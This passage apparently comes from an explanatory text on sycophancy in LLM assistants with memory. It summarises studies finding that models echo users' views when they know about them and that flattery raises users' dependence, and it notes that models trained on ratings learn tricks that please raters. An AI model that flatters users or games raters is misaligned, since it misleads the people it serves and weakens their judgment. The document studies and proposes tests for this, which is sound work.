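An assistant can adapt its opinions to its user without further training if it can read about her in its memory. Shomik Jain and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Models generally agreed more with a user when they had information about her, and summaries like those assistants keep in memory had the largest effect. Models echoed her viewpoint more only when they could infer it from the conversations. The effects varied between models, so a developer would have to measure them for each one.

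People may not object to being influenced by an agent. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains a model on ratings or repeat visits would therefore reward it for influencing users as well as for helping them.

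Collecting ratings from people other than the user is a partial remedy. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, and an outside rater can't judge well whether an answer suits a particular user.

To test the effect of memory, a developer can again compare the assistant's answers to the same question with and without the stored notes. The user's opinions should not affect whether the assistant says an invoice is overdue, but many questions are less clear-cut. An assistant that knows its user is nervous about money might reasonably phrase the answer more gently, and someone then has to decide whether the gentler version still tells her that she must pay by Friday.
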